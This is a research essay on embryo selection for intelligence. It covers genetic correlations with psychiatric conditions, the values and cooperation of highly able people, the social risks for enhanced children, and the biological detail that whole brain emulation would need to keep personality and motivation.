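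Evidence suggests that the genetic variants that raise intelligence test scores tend to lower the risk of most psychiatric conditions, with autism as the main exception.

### Genetic correlations with intelligence

The evidence is strongest for schizophrenia, which causes hallucinations and delusions and often dulls emotion and motivation. Watson, Zvrskovec and colleagues (2026), in *Splitting schizophrenia*, estimate its genetic correlation with IQ at −0.22. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia*, a 2018 review, reports that earlier studies had consistently found a correlation of about −0.2.

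Other conditions have had less attention. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* (Keser, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11 of them. *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (Grotzinger and colleagues, 2025) combined data on more than a million cases and sorted the 14 conditions into five groups that share much of their genetic risk. The figure for autism comes from a 2016 study of 112,151 people in UK Biobank, *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health*.

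| Condition | Genetic correlation with intelligence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.22 | Watson and colleagues |
| Bipolar disorder | −0.07 | Watson and colleagues |
| Depression | −0.10 | Keser and colleagues |
| Anxiety, with depression and post-traumatic stress | −0.27 | Grotzinger and colleagues; intelligence in childhood |
| Addictions | −0.40 | Grotzinger and colleagues |
| Autism | 0.19 | 2016 study; one short reasoning test |
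| ADHD | Probably negative | Inferred from schooling and diagnoses |
| Anorexia | Unclear | No consistent result for its group |

*Genome-wide association study of school grades identifies genetic overlap* cites a strong negative genetic correlation between attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and education. Anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder belong to the same group of conditions. Genetic risk for that group is associated with poorer scores on a memory test (−0.33), but not consistently with lower intelligence.

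*Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* found that genetic risk for bipolar disorder and anorexia was more closely linked to verbal reasoning, while genetic risk for ADHD was more closely linked to nonverbal skills. The kind of test used for a company's score could therefore affect how much selection changes each risk.

All these figures could change as the data improve. In 2018 the largest GWAS of intelligence, by Savage and colleagues, covered 269,867 people. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) covered 490,700 people, partly by estimating scores for UK Biobank volunteers who had never taken the reasoning test. Those who had taken it were better educated than the rest, and that kind of selection can distort genetic correlations.

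The same study looked at rare, damaging variants, which correlations based on common variants leave out. It identified 26 genes in which such variants are associated with lower scores. Other researchers have linked a few of these genes to autism or schizophrenia. Screening embryos for damage to those genes might raise intelligence and lower psychiatric risk together, but only for the few families who carry the damaging variants.

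### Where schooling and intelligence disagree

Variants that raise the risk of bipolar disorder tend to lower test scores slightly but lengthen schooling. Keser and colleagues put the genetic correlation between bipolar disorder and education at 0.13. Schizophrenia has a genetic correlation close to zero with education, but a clearly negative one with IQ. Autism correlates positively with both, and more strongly with education (0.34 in the 2016 study).

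Watson and colleagues explain the odd result for schizophrenia by splitting its genetic risk in two, using the subtraction method that Demange and colleagues had applied to education. About 46% of the risk is shared with bipolar disorder, and this part correlates with education at 0.11. The remaining 54% is specific to schizophrenia and correlates with education at −0.06, so the two correlations nearly cancel out. Both parts correlate negatively with IQ, at −0.07 for the shared part and −0.24 for the specific part.

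The effects on any one person are tiny. Among 381,688 people in UK Biobank, those whose score for the shared part was one standard deviation higher averaged 0.14 more years of education (about seven weeks).

Schooling probably differs from intelligence here because it also depends on traits other than ability. Demange and colleagues found that the non-cognitive part of educational attainment has a positive genetic correlation with schizophrenia. So parents who chose an embryo using a score based partly on education might slightly raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder, whereas a score based only on intelligence tests would slightly lower it.

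### Diagnoses among people with high scores

In 2018, Karpinski and colleagues surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. The members reported mood disorders at a higher rate than the national average, which gave some support to the popular idea that very clever people are prone to mental illness.

In *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity*, Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) point out that Mensa members are an unusual sample of highly intelligent people. Children often take an IQ test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem, and members must also choose to join. Suppose that 10% of highly intelligent people have some condition, and that having it doubles the chance of being tested and joining. About 18% of members will then have the condition, even if intelligence has no effect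 on it.

To avoid this problem, Williams and colleagues used UK Biobank, whose volunteers hadn't joined because of their intelligence. They compared 16,137 people who scored at least 2 SDs above the British average with 236,273 who scored within 2 SDs of it. The high scorers had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. The groups didn't differ significantly in other mental disorders, but the database had too few cases of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or anorexia to draw conclusions about those.

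Some of the advantage may come from easier lives. The high scorers also had 38% lower odds of having been abused as children, which would help explain why fewer of them had post-traumatic stress. Choosing an embryo for its genes doesn't improve the home the child grows up in.

UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general public, so a study of nearly everyone is better evidence. Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, matched the conscription tests of 272,351 Norwegian men with their doctors' diagnoses between the ages of 36 and 40. Of the men in the lowest of nine ability bands, 30% had been diagnosed with a mental disorder, compared with 10% in the highest. The rate fell steadily all the way to the highest band, but that band includes everyone above the 96th percentile, so a rise among the few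 men with IQs above 145 could have gone unnoticed. Brighter men may also be less inclined to see a doctor.

Each extra 7.5 IQ points was associated with 21% lower odds of schizophrenia, 27% lower odds of ADHD and 13% lower odds of depression. Between brothers, the reductions were smaller, at 12%, 17% and 6%, so family background explains only part of the pattern.

Bipolar disorder had the weakest link with ability, at 6% lower odds. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a 2023 review, describes two earlier studies that found a higher risk among able people, one of New Zealanders born in 1972–73 and one of Swedish school leavers. The Swedish result may reflect the link between bipolar disorder and schooling rather than ability. The New Zealand study used IQ but followed only about 1,000 people born in one city, few of whom would have developed the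 condition. The Norwegian figures therefore deserve more weight.

### What a gain in intelligence would do to prevalence

In the liability-threshold model, each person has a liability to a condition, which is the sum of many genetic and environmental influences. Liability follows a normal curve across the population, and people above a fixed threshold develop the condition. Changing the average liability therefore changes how many people develop it.

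Suppose that 1% of people develop schizophrenia, which puts the threshold 2.33 SDs above the average. Twin studies cited by Watson and colleagues estimate the heritability of schizophrenia at 65% to 80%. With 0.7 for schizophrenia and 0.6 for intelligence, the formula for a correlated response predicts that a gain of 1 SD in intelligence would change liability by

$$1 \times (-0.22) \times \sqrt{0.7/0.6} \approx -0.24$$

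The threshold is now 2.56 SDs above the new average, and 0.52% of people exceed it, just over half the starting rate. The table shows the same calculation for bipolar disorder and autism, with the starting rate and heritability unchanged so that the conditions are easy to compare.

| Gain in intelligence | Schizophrenia | Bipolar disorder | Autism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.49 SD (best of ten embryos today) | 0.73% | 0.91% | 1.3% |
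| 1 SD | 0.52% | 0.82% | 1.7% |
| 3 SD | 0.12% | 0.53% | 4.4% |

The Norwegian data allow a rough check of the model. Only about 60% of an ordinary 15-point IQ difference between two people is genetic, so the model predicts a smaller gap in liability between them than selection would produce. If shared genes were the only link between intelligence and schizophrenia, the brighter person's odds of schizophrenia would be about 0.67 times the other's. Nordmo and colleagues' results imply 0.62 for men in general and 0.77 for brothers, so the model is about right within the normal range of IQ.

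Part of the correlation probably arises because genes affect intelligence, which in turn affects psychiatric risk (vertical pleiotropy). Watson and colleagues cite evidence that intelligence itself protects against schizophrenia, and that about a third of the risk captured by polygenic scores acts through cognition. Their own analysis also found signs that some variants affect the two traits separately.

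The autism column is the least certain, since it depends on one ten-year-old estimate. If the true correlation were 0.10, a gain of 3 SDs would raise the rate to 2.3% instead of 4.4%. The study of disorder-specific effects gives some support for a real link, because it found that autism's genetic association with cognition held up best in comparisons within families. A society with several times as many autistic people would probably differ from ours in its manners and interests, but there's no reason to expect it to care less about fairness or cruelty.

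### Selecting against unusual minds

Parents who disliked that prospect could also select against autism. A participant in the online discussion *People who want genius superbabies* expects most parents to do so, and to select just as hard against bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. The participant fears the result more than any side effect of selecting for intelligence, because most of the brilliant and creative people they have met had one of these conditions or a relative who did. Selecting against the conditions might therefore benefit the average child but leave humanity with fewer exceptional minds. The participant admits that this evidence is only anecdotal.

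*The vision of Bill Thurston*, a 2025 essay, makes a similar case using the example of the mathematician William Thurston, who was born with a squint and had no depth perception. A colleague considered him probably the best geometric thinker in history. As a small boy he decided to practise visualising things every day, and the essay raises the possibility that his eyesight pushed him into it. Thurston credited the practice for his ability and rejected the idea that his eyesight was responsible. More than 1% of children have a squint, and hardly any become great geometers. One commenter objects that these children's difficulties have to count too.

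The essay's writer argues that governments shouldn't forbid people to pass on their own traits, but doesn't advise parents to leave such conditions alone. The writer, who reports being "a little schizoid", has few lasting friendships but values the independence of mind that seems to come with being that way. This independence bears directly on human values because people who care little for others' approval are sometimes the first to reject a cruel custom.

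Some evidence links psychiatric risk to creativity. Watson and colleagues cite work that associates creativity with polygenic scores for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and the GWAS of school grades reports genetic overlap between language ability, psychiatric conditions and creativity. But researchers have no agreed test of creativity, and even a trivial effect can be statistically significant in a very large sample. The benefits of such variants can also be small, as with the seven extra weeks of education.

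Even a weak genetic link could matter at the extremes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that liability to bipolar disorder has a genetic correlation of 0.2 with creativity, that the two are equally heritable, and that a polygenic score explains 5% of the variation in liability. Parents who picked the lowest-scoring of ten embryos would cut their child's risk of the disorder from 1% to about 0.5%. Average creativity among children selected this way would fall by only 0.05 SD, but the number more than 3 SDs above today's average would drop from about 1,350 per million to 1,150.

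On those assumptions, a million such choices would result in about 4,900 fewer cases of bipolar disorder and about 200 fewer exceptionally creative people. Most parents would accept that trade-off for their own child. Selecting against other psychiatric conditions would also cause this kind of loss, because their genetic risks overlap. The genetic correlation between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is about 0.68, so parents who selected only against schizophrenia would remove many of the same variants.

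## How do the values and social lives of very intelligent people turn out?

People who scored extremely high on ability tests as children are the closest living match to strongly enhanced adults, although nobody chose their genes. Researchers have followed some of them for half a century and asked them what they care about.

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began the first large study of very intelligent children in 1921. He followed about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of 135 or more, and found them healthier and more sociable than the popular image of the sickly, friendless prodigy suggested. But teachers nominated most of the children he tested, so he probably missed bright pupils they overlooked. Nearly all the children he followed were white, many came from comfortable homes, and he had no comparison group from similar families. He also gave them advice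 and wrote them letters of recommendation, which contributed to the success he was measuring.

### What precocious children came to care about

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) selects children by test scores instead of teachers' opinions. Children of about 12 who enter a talent search take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. SMPY has tracked more than 5,000 of them since 1971, according to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness?* (2022). Several hundred scored at least 700 in maths or 630 in verbal before they turned 13, which only one child in 10,000 does. On a normal curve, that is about 3.7 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of roughly 156.

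SMPY's members have had impressive careers. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) followed 1,650 people from the top 1% and found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university and that the group held 681 patents. The surveys at about age 50 also asked people in their own words what made their lives worth living. The table shows how many mentioned family and how many mentioned work.

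| Childhood score | Family: men | Family: women | Work: men | Work: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 60% | 69% | 12% | 14% |
| Top 1 in 200 | 60% | 66% | 20% | 18% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 68% | 75% | 18% | 25% |

The most able group mentioned family slightly more than the others did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if intelligence weakened people's attachment to their families. Three-quarters of the men and two-thirds of the women in that group had children.

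The men in the ablest group cared more than the women about a high income and being the best in their field, and the women cared more about close relationships and about nobody being in need. Across a long list of such items, the sex differences in this group correlated at about 0.76 with those in the less selective groups. Researchers have found similar differences in the general population, so people with an IQ of 156 apparently have much the same range of priorities as everybody else.

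They were also contented, with both men and women scoring in the top quarter on several standard measures of wellbeing. About 70% donated the $20 they had earned for completing the survey so that bright children from poor families could attend a summer programme. The donation was small relative to their median incomes ($170,000 for men and $101,000 for women), and it helped children rather like the ones they had been.

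These answers are better evidence of love of family than of concern for strangers. An executive can love his children and still treat his employees ruthlessly, and SMPY didn't survey participants' employees. Nearly a third of the most able group never replied, and the most isolated or unhappy may be among them.

### Cooperation and its limits

Experiments can test behaviour that surveys miss. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) had students at a British university take an abstract reasoning test and return two days later to play games for money. In the main version, they split the students into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group without telling them why. Across all versions, 792 people took part.

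The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate earn 48 points each, and two who defect earn 25 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there is a 75% chance of another with the same partner. Suppose that your partner will cooperate until you defect, and then defect for good. Your expected earnings from always cooperating, and from defecting at once and ever after, are

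$$\frac{48}{1-0.75}=192 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50+\frac{0.75\times 25}{1-0.75}=125$$

so defecting gains 2 points now and loses 69 later.

The two groups cooperated at similar rates in their first few games. By the end of the session, the higher-scoring group was cooperating 80% to 90% of the time and the lower-scoring group about 40%. When the researchers asked participants afterwards why they had cooperated, the two groups were equally likely to say that it felt right or made them feel nice.

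Proto and colleagues think the lower scorers made more mistakes in carrying out a plan that both groups had. They model the chance of a mistake as

$$P(\text{mistake})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda\,(u_1-u_2)}}$$

where $u_1$ is the long-run value of the better action, $u_2$ is the value of the worse one, and $\lambda$ is a person's accuracy, which rises with test score. A player with $\lambda = 0$ might as well toss a coin. Small differences in accuracy can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each player in one group wrongly defects in 2% of rounds and each player in the other in 10%. Over four rounds, the average length of a game, about 85% of pairs in the first group will get through without a mistake, but only 43% in the second. People whose partners let them down then become warier of the next partner.

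The detailed results fit this account. Lower scorers more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated. In a game where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups did equally well. Impatience could also explain that result, and genetic evidence links intelligence with patience. But a session lasted only 45 minutes, so nobody had to wait long for the rewards of cooperating.

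If this explanation is right, intelligence helps people act consistently on the aims they already have. It would help a kind person remember promises and also help a fraudster avoid mistakes.

Higher scorers were generous only in some circumstances. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Cooperating with a trustworthy partner still earned more points than defecting, but the advantage had fallen from 67 points to 21. Higher scorers were also, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected. In an earlier experiment that Proto and colleagues describe, players with higher IQs sent more money to a stranger who might keep it. As recipients, they returned more than others did to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

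This is reciprocity, a human value, and it didn't depend on expecting to meet again, because the players faced each other only once. The result gives some reason to hope that intelligent people will repay fair treatment even when they could safely keep everything. But someone with a chance to seize lasting power would face a much greater temptation.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that disclosing players' intelligence scores reduced cooperation, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In another game, both players wanted to coordinate but each preferred a different outcome. When the two outcomes were not very unequal, higher scorers who knew the scores tried to force the one they preferred. This is worrying for enhanced children, because their classmates and colleagues might well know about their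 genes.

When sessions mixed higher and lower scorers without such labels, cooperation rose over time in both groups. Their earnings had nearly converged by the end, so the higher scorers don't seem to have exploited the others. The higher scorers also cooperated about as much as those who played only among themselves.

### Political beliefs within one family

*Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* (Dolan, 2024) reports a study by Tobias Edwards and colleagues of 213 pairs of American siblings who grew up together. Both siblings were biological children of the family in 82 pairs, both were adopted in 96, and one was adopted in 35. The researchers had the siblings' IQ scores and calculated polygenic scores for cognitive performance and education. The sibling with the higher IQ or polygenic scores tended to be more liberal. Both IQ and the polygenic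 scores also predicted each of the study's separate measures, including authoritarianism, egalitarianism and religiousness.

Parents who choose an embryo are choosing between potential siblings, so this is the right comparison for them. It suggests that if conservative Americans in the 1980s had picked the embryo with the highest score, their child would have tended to agree with them a little less.

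The study can't prove that the genes caused the difference. Only the biological siblings inherited a random mix of genes from the same two parents, while children from different birth families can also differ in ancestry and in their mothers' health during pregnancy. Some variants might affect politics without affecting intelligence. Comparing biological siblings is also imperfect, because they influence each other. If a boy avoids books because his sister is the studious one, the comparison will exaggerate the effect of her genes. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, tested such comparisons with family data and simulations and found that they generally fail to isolate the direct effects of a person's own genes.

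The direction of the effect may not last either. Earlier research usually found that more intelligent people were more conservative about economics, but in this sample, surveyed about politics around 2017, they were less conservative. Edwards concludes that culture probably determines which beliefs intelligent people favour, and points out that intellectuals have supported tyrannies. *It matters what and where we measure*, a study of Swedish twins, similarly concludes that the effect of education on ideology probably varies with time and place. Parents choosing an embryo today therefore can't know how intelligence will affect their child's politics in 2050.

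Whichever way that is, many of the enhanced children in one country would probably lean the same way. Whether the resulting shift in average opinion counted as value drift would depend partly on how the children reached their views. Parents might come to endorse a view their child reached by weighing the evidence better, but they would have less reason to endorse one the child merely picked up from other clever people.

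### Do intelligent people reason better or just argue better?

Dan Kahan and colleagues raised the possibility that able people mostly use their ability to defend what they already believe. They showed some people a table of results from a supposed trial of a skin cream, with numbers that were easy to misread. Those who were good with numbers more often drew the right conclusion. Others saw the same numbers presented as the results of a gun-control law. They tended to draw the conclusion that suited their politics, and the most numerate were the most divided. Researchers call this motivated numeracy.

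Such a tendency would lead enhanced children to keep the commitments they learned at home, because they could find a flaw in any argument against those commitments. But they would be just as good at defending a cruel belief, and a society led by such people might have kept burning witches for longer.

Most attempts to reproduce the result have failed. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four failed replications, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). In a letter printed in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that an earlier failed replication had differed from his study in the number of people and in how widely they varied in numeracy and politics. His objection was fair, since a small sample can easily miss a real effect, and one large online study did reproduce his result. But in *No association between numerical ability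 and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand used a large sample drawn to represent the US public and again found no such effect.

The better evidence therefore suggests that ability with numbers doesn't make people more biased. It doesn't seem to protect them from bias either, since Stagnaro and colleagues found no association between the two. An enhanced child would probably be about as prone as other people to believing what is convenient.

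### Growing up without equals

One reason to hope that enhanced children will keep human values is that they would have ordinary childhoods. A child with a predicted advantage of 7 IQ points seems likely to have one, but a child 7 standard deviations above average could grow up without anybody to talk to as an equal, even with loving parents and a good local school.

*Downside risks of genomic selection* warns that such children might lack suitable friends, mentors and schools, and that other people might envy or resent them. They could also be exhausting to raise if they slept badly, had more extreme emotions or were "more cleverly troublesome". According to the essay, parents who go to so much effort for a child are probably unusually caring.

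tsvibt describes how such a childhood could change what a person cares about. A very bright child quickly works out what a rule implies, follows it, and then discovers that the adults were only pretending to follow it. The child may conclude that society isn't good and look for a way to overturn it alone. A shortage of friends could have a similar effect, by attracting the child to ambitious projects that need nobody else's help or permission. tsvibt suspects that experiences like these lead some people to try to build advanced AI, but admits to having no idea how common this is. Add the overconfidence that can come from rarely being corrected, and a child with ordinary sympathies might grow up with little respect for other people's judgement.

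Schools usually let very able children skip grades, and parents and teachers often fear that this will harm them socially. To check, SMPY's researchers compared members' school histories with their wellbeing at 50. Those who had finished school early or taken more advanced courses were about as content as the rest.

The most intelligent children may fare worse if schools hold them back. Miraca Gross, an Australian researcher, followed 60 children with IQs of 160 or more for about 20 years. Most of those who skipped at least two grades grew up satisfied with their lives and had good friendships and relationships. Many of those who skipped one grade or none had serious difficulty making friends. The schools decided who could skip, so they may have picked children who already got on well with others, which would exaggerate the benefit of skipping. Still, the results fit tsvibt's idea that isolation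 comes from the company a child has, not from intelligence itself.

Grade skipping can't solve the problem for a child 7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, because a nine-year-old who is already intellectually ahead of the teachers gains little from joining a class of twelve-year-olds.

### A lone prodigy or a cohort

A city of a million people has roughly 12,000 children of any given age, so about one of them is at the level of SMPY's ablest group. If 1% of the city's parents had strongly enhanced children, there would be about 120 in each year, enough to fill several classes. tsvibt thinks that if many very bright children could spend time together, they would largely avoid the drift toward solitary projects and be more inclined to work with other people. He calls this speculative, but the mechanism is plausible. Friends who are just as quick can also point out a child's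 mistakes, a kind of correction that a lone prodigy seldom gets.

A cohort could bring a different problem, because teenagers take many of their opinions from friends. If 120 enhanced children mostly knew each other, they could develop their own moral outlook, including a low opinion of everybody else. Separate schools would give them equals but also label them, which could make them trust other people less. Lambrecht and colleagues found that higher scorers trust people less when they know those people have scored lower, but the study's subjects were adults playing for points, which is weak evidence about how to run a school. An ordinary school that had several enhanced children in each year, and taught them separately only in the subjects where they were far ahead, might avoid both problems. The first enhanced children, though, would probably have no cohort.

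SMPY can't show how either arrangement would work at 7 SDs, the level that supporters of strong enhancement want. Its members' answers stay steady as the cut-off for joining a group rises by 1.4 SDs, from about 2.3 to 3.7, but 7 SDs is another 3.3 above that.

SMPY's members also grew up with parents who had not selected them for intelligence. Researchers sent them occasional surveys, which they could ignore. The first strongly enhanced children would know that their parents had chosen them for their intelligence, perhaps at great expense, and doctors, journalists and relatives would be waiting to see how they turned out. A child might respond by working hard to please these adults or by rejecting their values.

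Terman got involved in his subjects' lives, and many of them knew from childhood that a famous professor had picked them out as gifted. This provides a little evidence about the effects of being labelled gifted. Carole and Charles Holahan studied the survivors decades later and found that those who had learned of their selection at a younger age were less likely to feel, in midlife, that they had lived up to their abilities, and had lower wellbeing at 80. The parents of an enhanced child could delay telling the child about the enhancement, but someone who had read about the family might do so first.

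## How much biological detail must an emulation copy to keep personality and motivation?

The builders of an emulation either lose whatever they don't copy or replace it with a guess. A map of the connections between neurons might preserve much of what a person knows, but it is less likely to preserve what the person wants. The same circuits behave differently when someone is hungry, frightened or in love, and much of that difference comes from chemicals that don't appear on the map.

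### Copying behaviour and copying its causes

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a roadmap that later researchers have built on. They treat a brain as a system whose state at any moment, $x(t)$, combines with the input it receives, $I(t)$, to produce its next state. The state also determines its behaviour, $O(t)$:

$$x(t+1)=f\big(I(t),\,x(t)\big),\qquad O(t)=g\big(x(t)\big)$$

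A simulation only needs to match the brain's behaviour, while an emulation must also match, at some chosen level of detail, the rule by which one brain state leads to the next. No model could follow a brain exactly for long, because tiny errors probably grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard: that the model's errors be smaller than the random noise already present in the brain.

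*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either remember the event or say that it couldn't. Motives raise the same problem, because the model could write tenderly about the writer's sister without anything in it that corresponds to missing her.

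The equations also help explain why omissions matter for motives. If the state $x$ contains no variable for hunger, the builders have fixed the model's appetite at one value, perhaps without noticing, and the model will respond to a slice of cake the same way before and after a large lunch.

### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail at which engineers could model a brain. The table condenses these levels, and its last column is an inference about what a model would lack if it stopped at each one. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Ion channels are pores that let a neuron produce electrical signals, and a neuromodulator is a chemical, such as dopamine, that changes how whole circuits respond.

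| Level | What the model contains | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: functional modules and brain regions | Information processing in parts that all humans share | Nearly everything individual |
| 3: groups of neurons | The average activity of each group and the links between groups | Single neurons, and so most specific memories and attachments |
| 4: spiking network | Each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses | The chemical conditions that alter how neurons respond |
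| 5: electrophysiology | Ion channels, voltages and the present effect of neuromodulators on each cell | The rise and fall of those chemicals |
| 6: metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | Slow changes in proteins and gene activity |
| 7: proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression | How proteins combine, and where they sit in the cell |
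| 8–9: protein complexes | The states and positions of those combinations | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 10–11: molecules and quantum effects | Individual molecules and their interactions | Probably nothing that matters |

A connectome maps the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It gives the basic structure of a level 4 model but doesn't include how readily each neuron fires or how strongly each synapse acts.

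Engineers could ignore the brain's finer details if it has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on exact details below some size. Computers have this property, since a program runs the same way whatever individual electrons do, but turbulent water doesn't. Nobody knows where the cut-off lies in a brain, but stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision.

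Modeling the brain at a higher level takes less computing power but requires more understanding. Engineers would have to know what every brain region does to build a model from regions, whereas a model built from molecules would mostly require knowledge of chemistry, plus an unmanageable amount of data.

Sandberg and Bostrom polled invited experts at a 2007 workshop, and the consensus was that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two participants thought that less detailed models might be enough, and two thought that early emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, considered level 4 the minimum for capturing anything specific to one person, but expected full accuracy to require level 6 or finer detail. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5. The poll was informal and is almost twenty years old, but the participants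 already tended to think that differences between individual brains depend on details finer than the wiring.

### Where emulation stands

By autumn 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had complete connectomes only for very small nervous systems, such as those of the worm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 in its brain. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. People have fully checked the computer tracing of only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

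Mapping cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm, but only roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain with 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and in the worm the figure is about half. Physical limits make whole-brain recording much less likely in mammals, so the builders of a human emulation would have to work out how most neurons behave from how they look. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem. Supercomputers have run networks close to the size of a human brain, but the neurons were very simplified and the connections weren't copied from a real person.

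Existing models also cover very short periods, whereas a motive such as a grudge can last for decades. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Extending the forecast to two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate.

### Why wiring may not fix motivation

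Engineers with a perfect wiring diagram of a brain would still have to infer how strong each synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. Nearly all existing wiring diagrams were made with electron microscopes, which show a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry. The shape gives some clues, but *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals. A connection's effect can therefore be ambiguous even if we know which chemicals the neuron makes.

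Neuromodulators pose a different problem because they also act outside synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom count about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, with others still undiscovered. They cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release is detectable up to 20 micrometres away. A sphere of that radius would hold about 17,000 synapses at the density measured in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Which synapses respond depends on where the dopamine receptors are, and an ordinary connectome doesn't include that information.

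Neuromodulators can also change which connections are effective at a given moment. In a small cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach, this allows the same wiring to produce several patterns of activity. Something similar presumably happens when a patient father becomes irritable after two nights without sleep, even though his connectome has hardly changed.

Slow processes inside neurons add to the problem. tsvibt says that scientists have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second but know little about processes that take longer than five seconds, which thinking also depends on. Most people working on emulation have set these processes aside because they have enough other problems to solve. Common antidepressants, for example, affect serotonin signalling within hours but usually take weeks to lift a person's mood, and researchers still disagree about why. This may be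 partly because cells gradually change which genes they use and which proteins they make. A model that leaves out these changes might reproduce a person's mood on the day of the scan, but that mood might then never improve or never worsen.

Waves of calcium spread through networks of glia, the brain's other main type of cell, and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom consider it possible, though not likely, that an emulation would need to include glia in detail. That would increase the storage required at least tenfold. The computing required would increase less, since glial signals take seconds instead of milliseconds.

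Some of what a scan misses probably doesn't matter. A frozen brain has lost its electrical activity, along with whatever the person was thinking about. But people have recovered from deep comas, and from near-drowning in water so cold that their brain activity stopped, and were still themselves. Whatever maintains character must therefore survive such an interruption, so it is presumably in the brain's lasting structure and chemistry. A well-preserved brain could still contain it even if today's microscopes can't detect it. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses. It can also label particular proteins, which could help engineers locate receptors.

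In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom rated it "very likely" that an emulation would need to include neuromodulators that were then unknown. They expected this to be only a minor difficulty because new chemicals could be modelled like familiar ones. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that most models still leave out neuromodulation. The equations may well be simple, but researchers still have to measure where each chemical goes and what it does there.

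### Signals in a worm

Researchers can directly test how well wiring predicts signalling in the worm *C. elegans*, because its connectome was published in 1986. Randi and colleagues bred worms whose neurons could be switched on with light and glowed when active. They stimulated one neuron at a time in 113 immobilized worms and recorded how the other neurons responded. They covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head.

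They then built a computer model from the connectome, used gene expression to estimate which synapses excite and which inhibit, and stimulated the same neurons in the model. Pairs of neurons with stronger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but the overall fit was poor. The model's $R^2$, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0, meaning it predicted the responses less accurately than simply using their average would have. Many pairs of neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no dependable response.

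Wrong guesses about synapse strength could have caused this, so the team used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The fit improved but was still poor. They also tested mutant worms that can't release peptides and certain other chemicals normally. The wiring predicted these worms' signals somewhat better, as one would expect if some signals in normal worms bypass the wiring.

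Randi and colleagues compared the two kinds of worm and identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only outside synapses, some in less than a second. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared.

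Signals outside synapses can't be the whole explanation, because the model also fit the mutants poorly. The modellers may have made wrong assumptions about how worm neurons work, and the engineered worms were much more sluggish than ordinary ones. Still, the worm's nervous system is the best mapped in the world, and the map alone was a poor guide to which neurons influence which.

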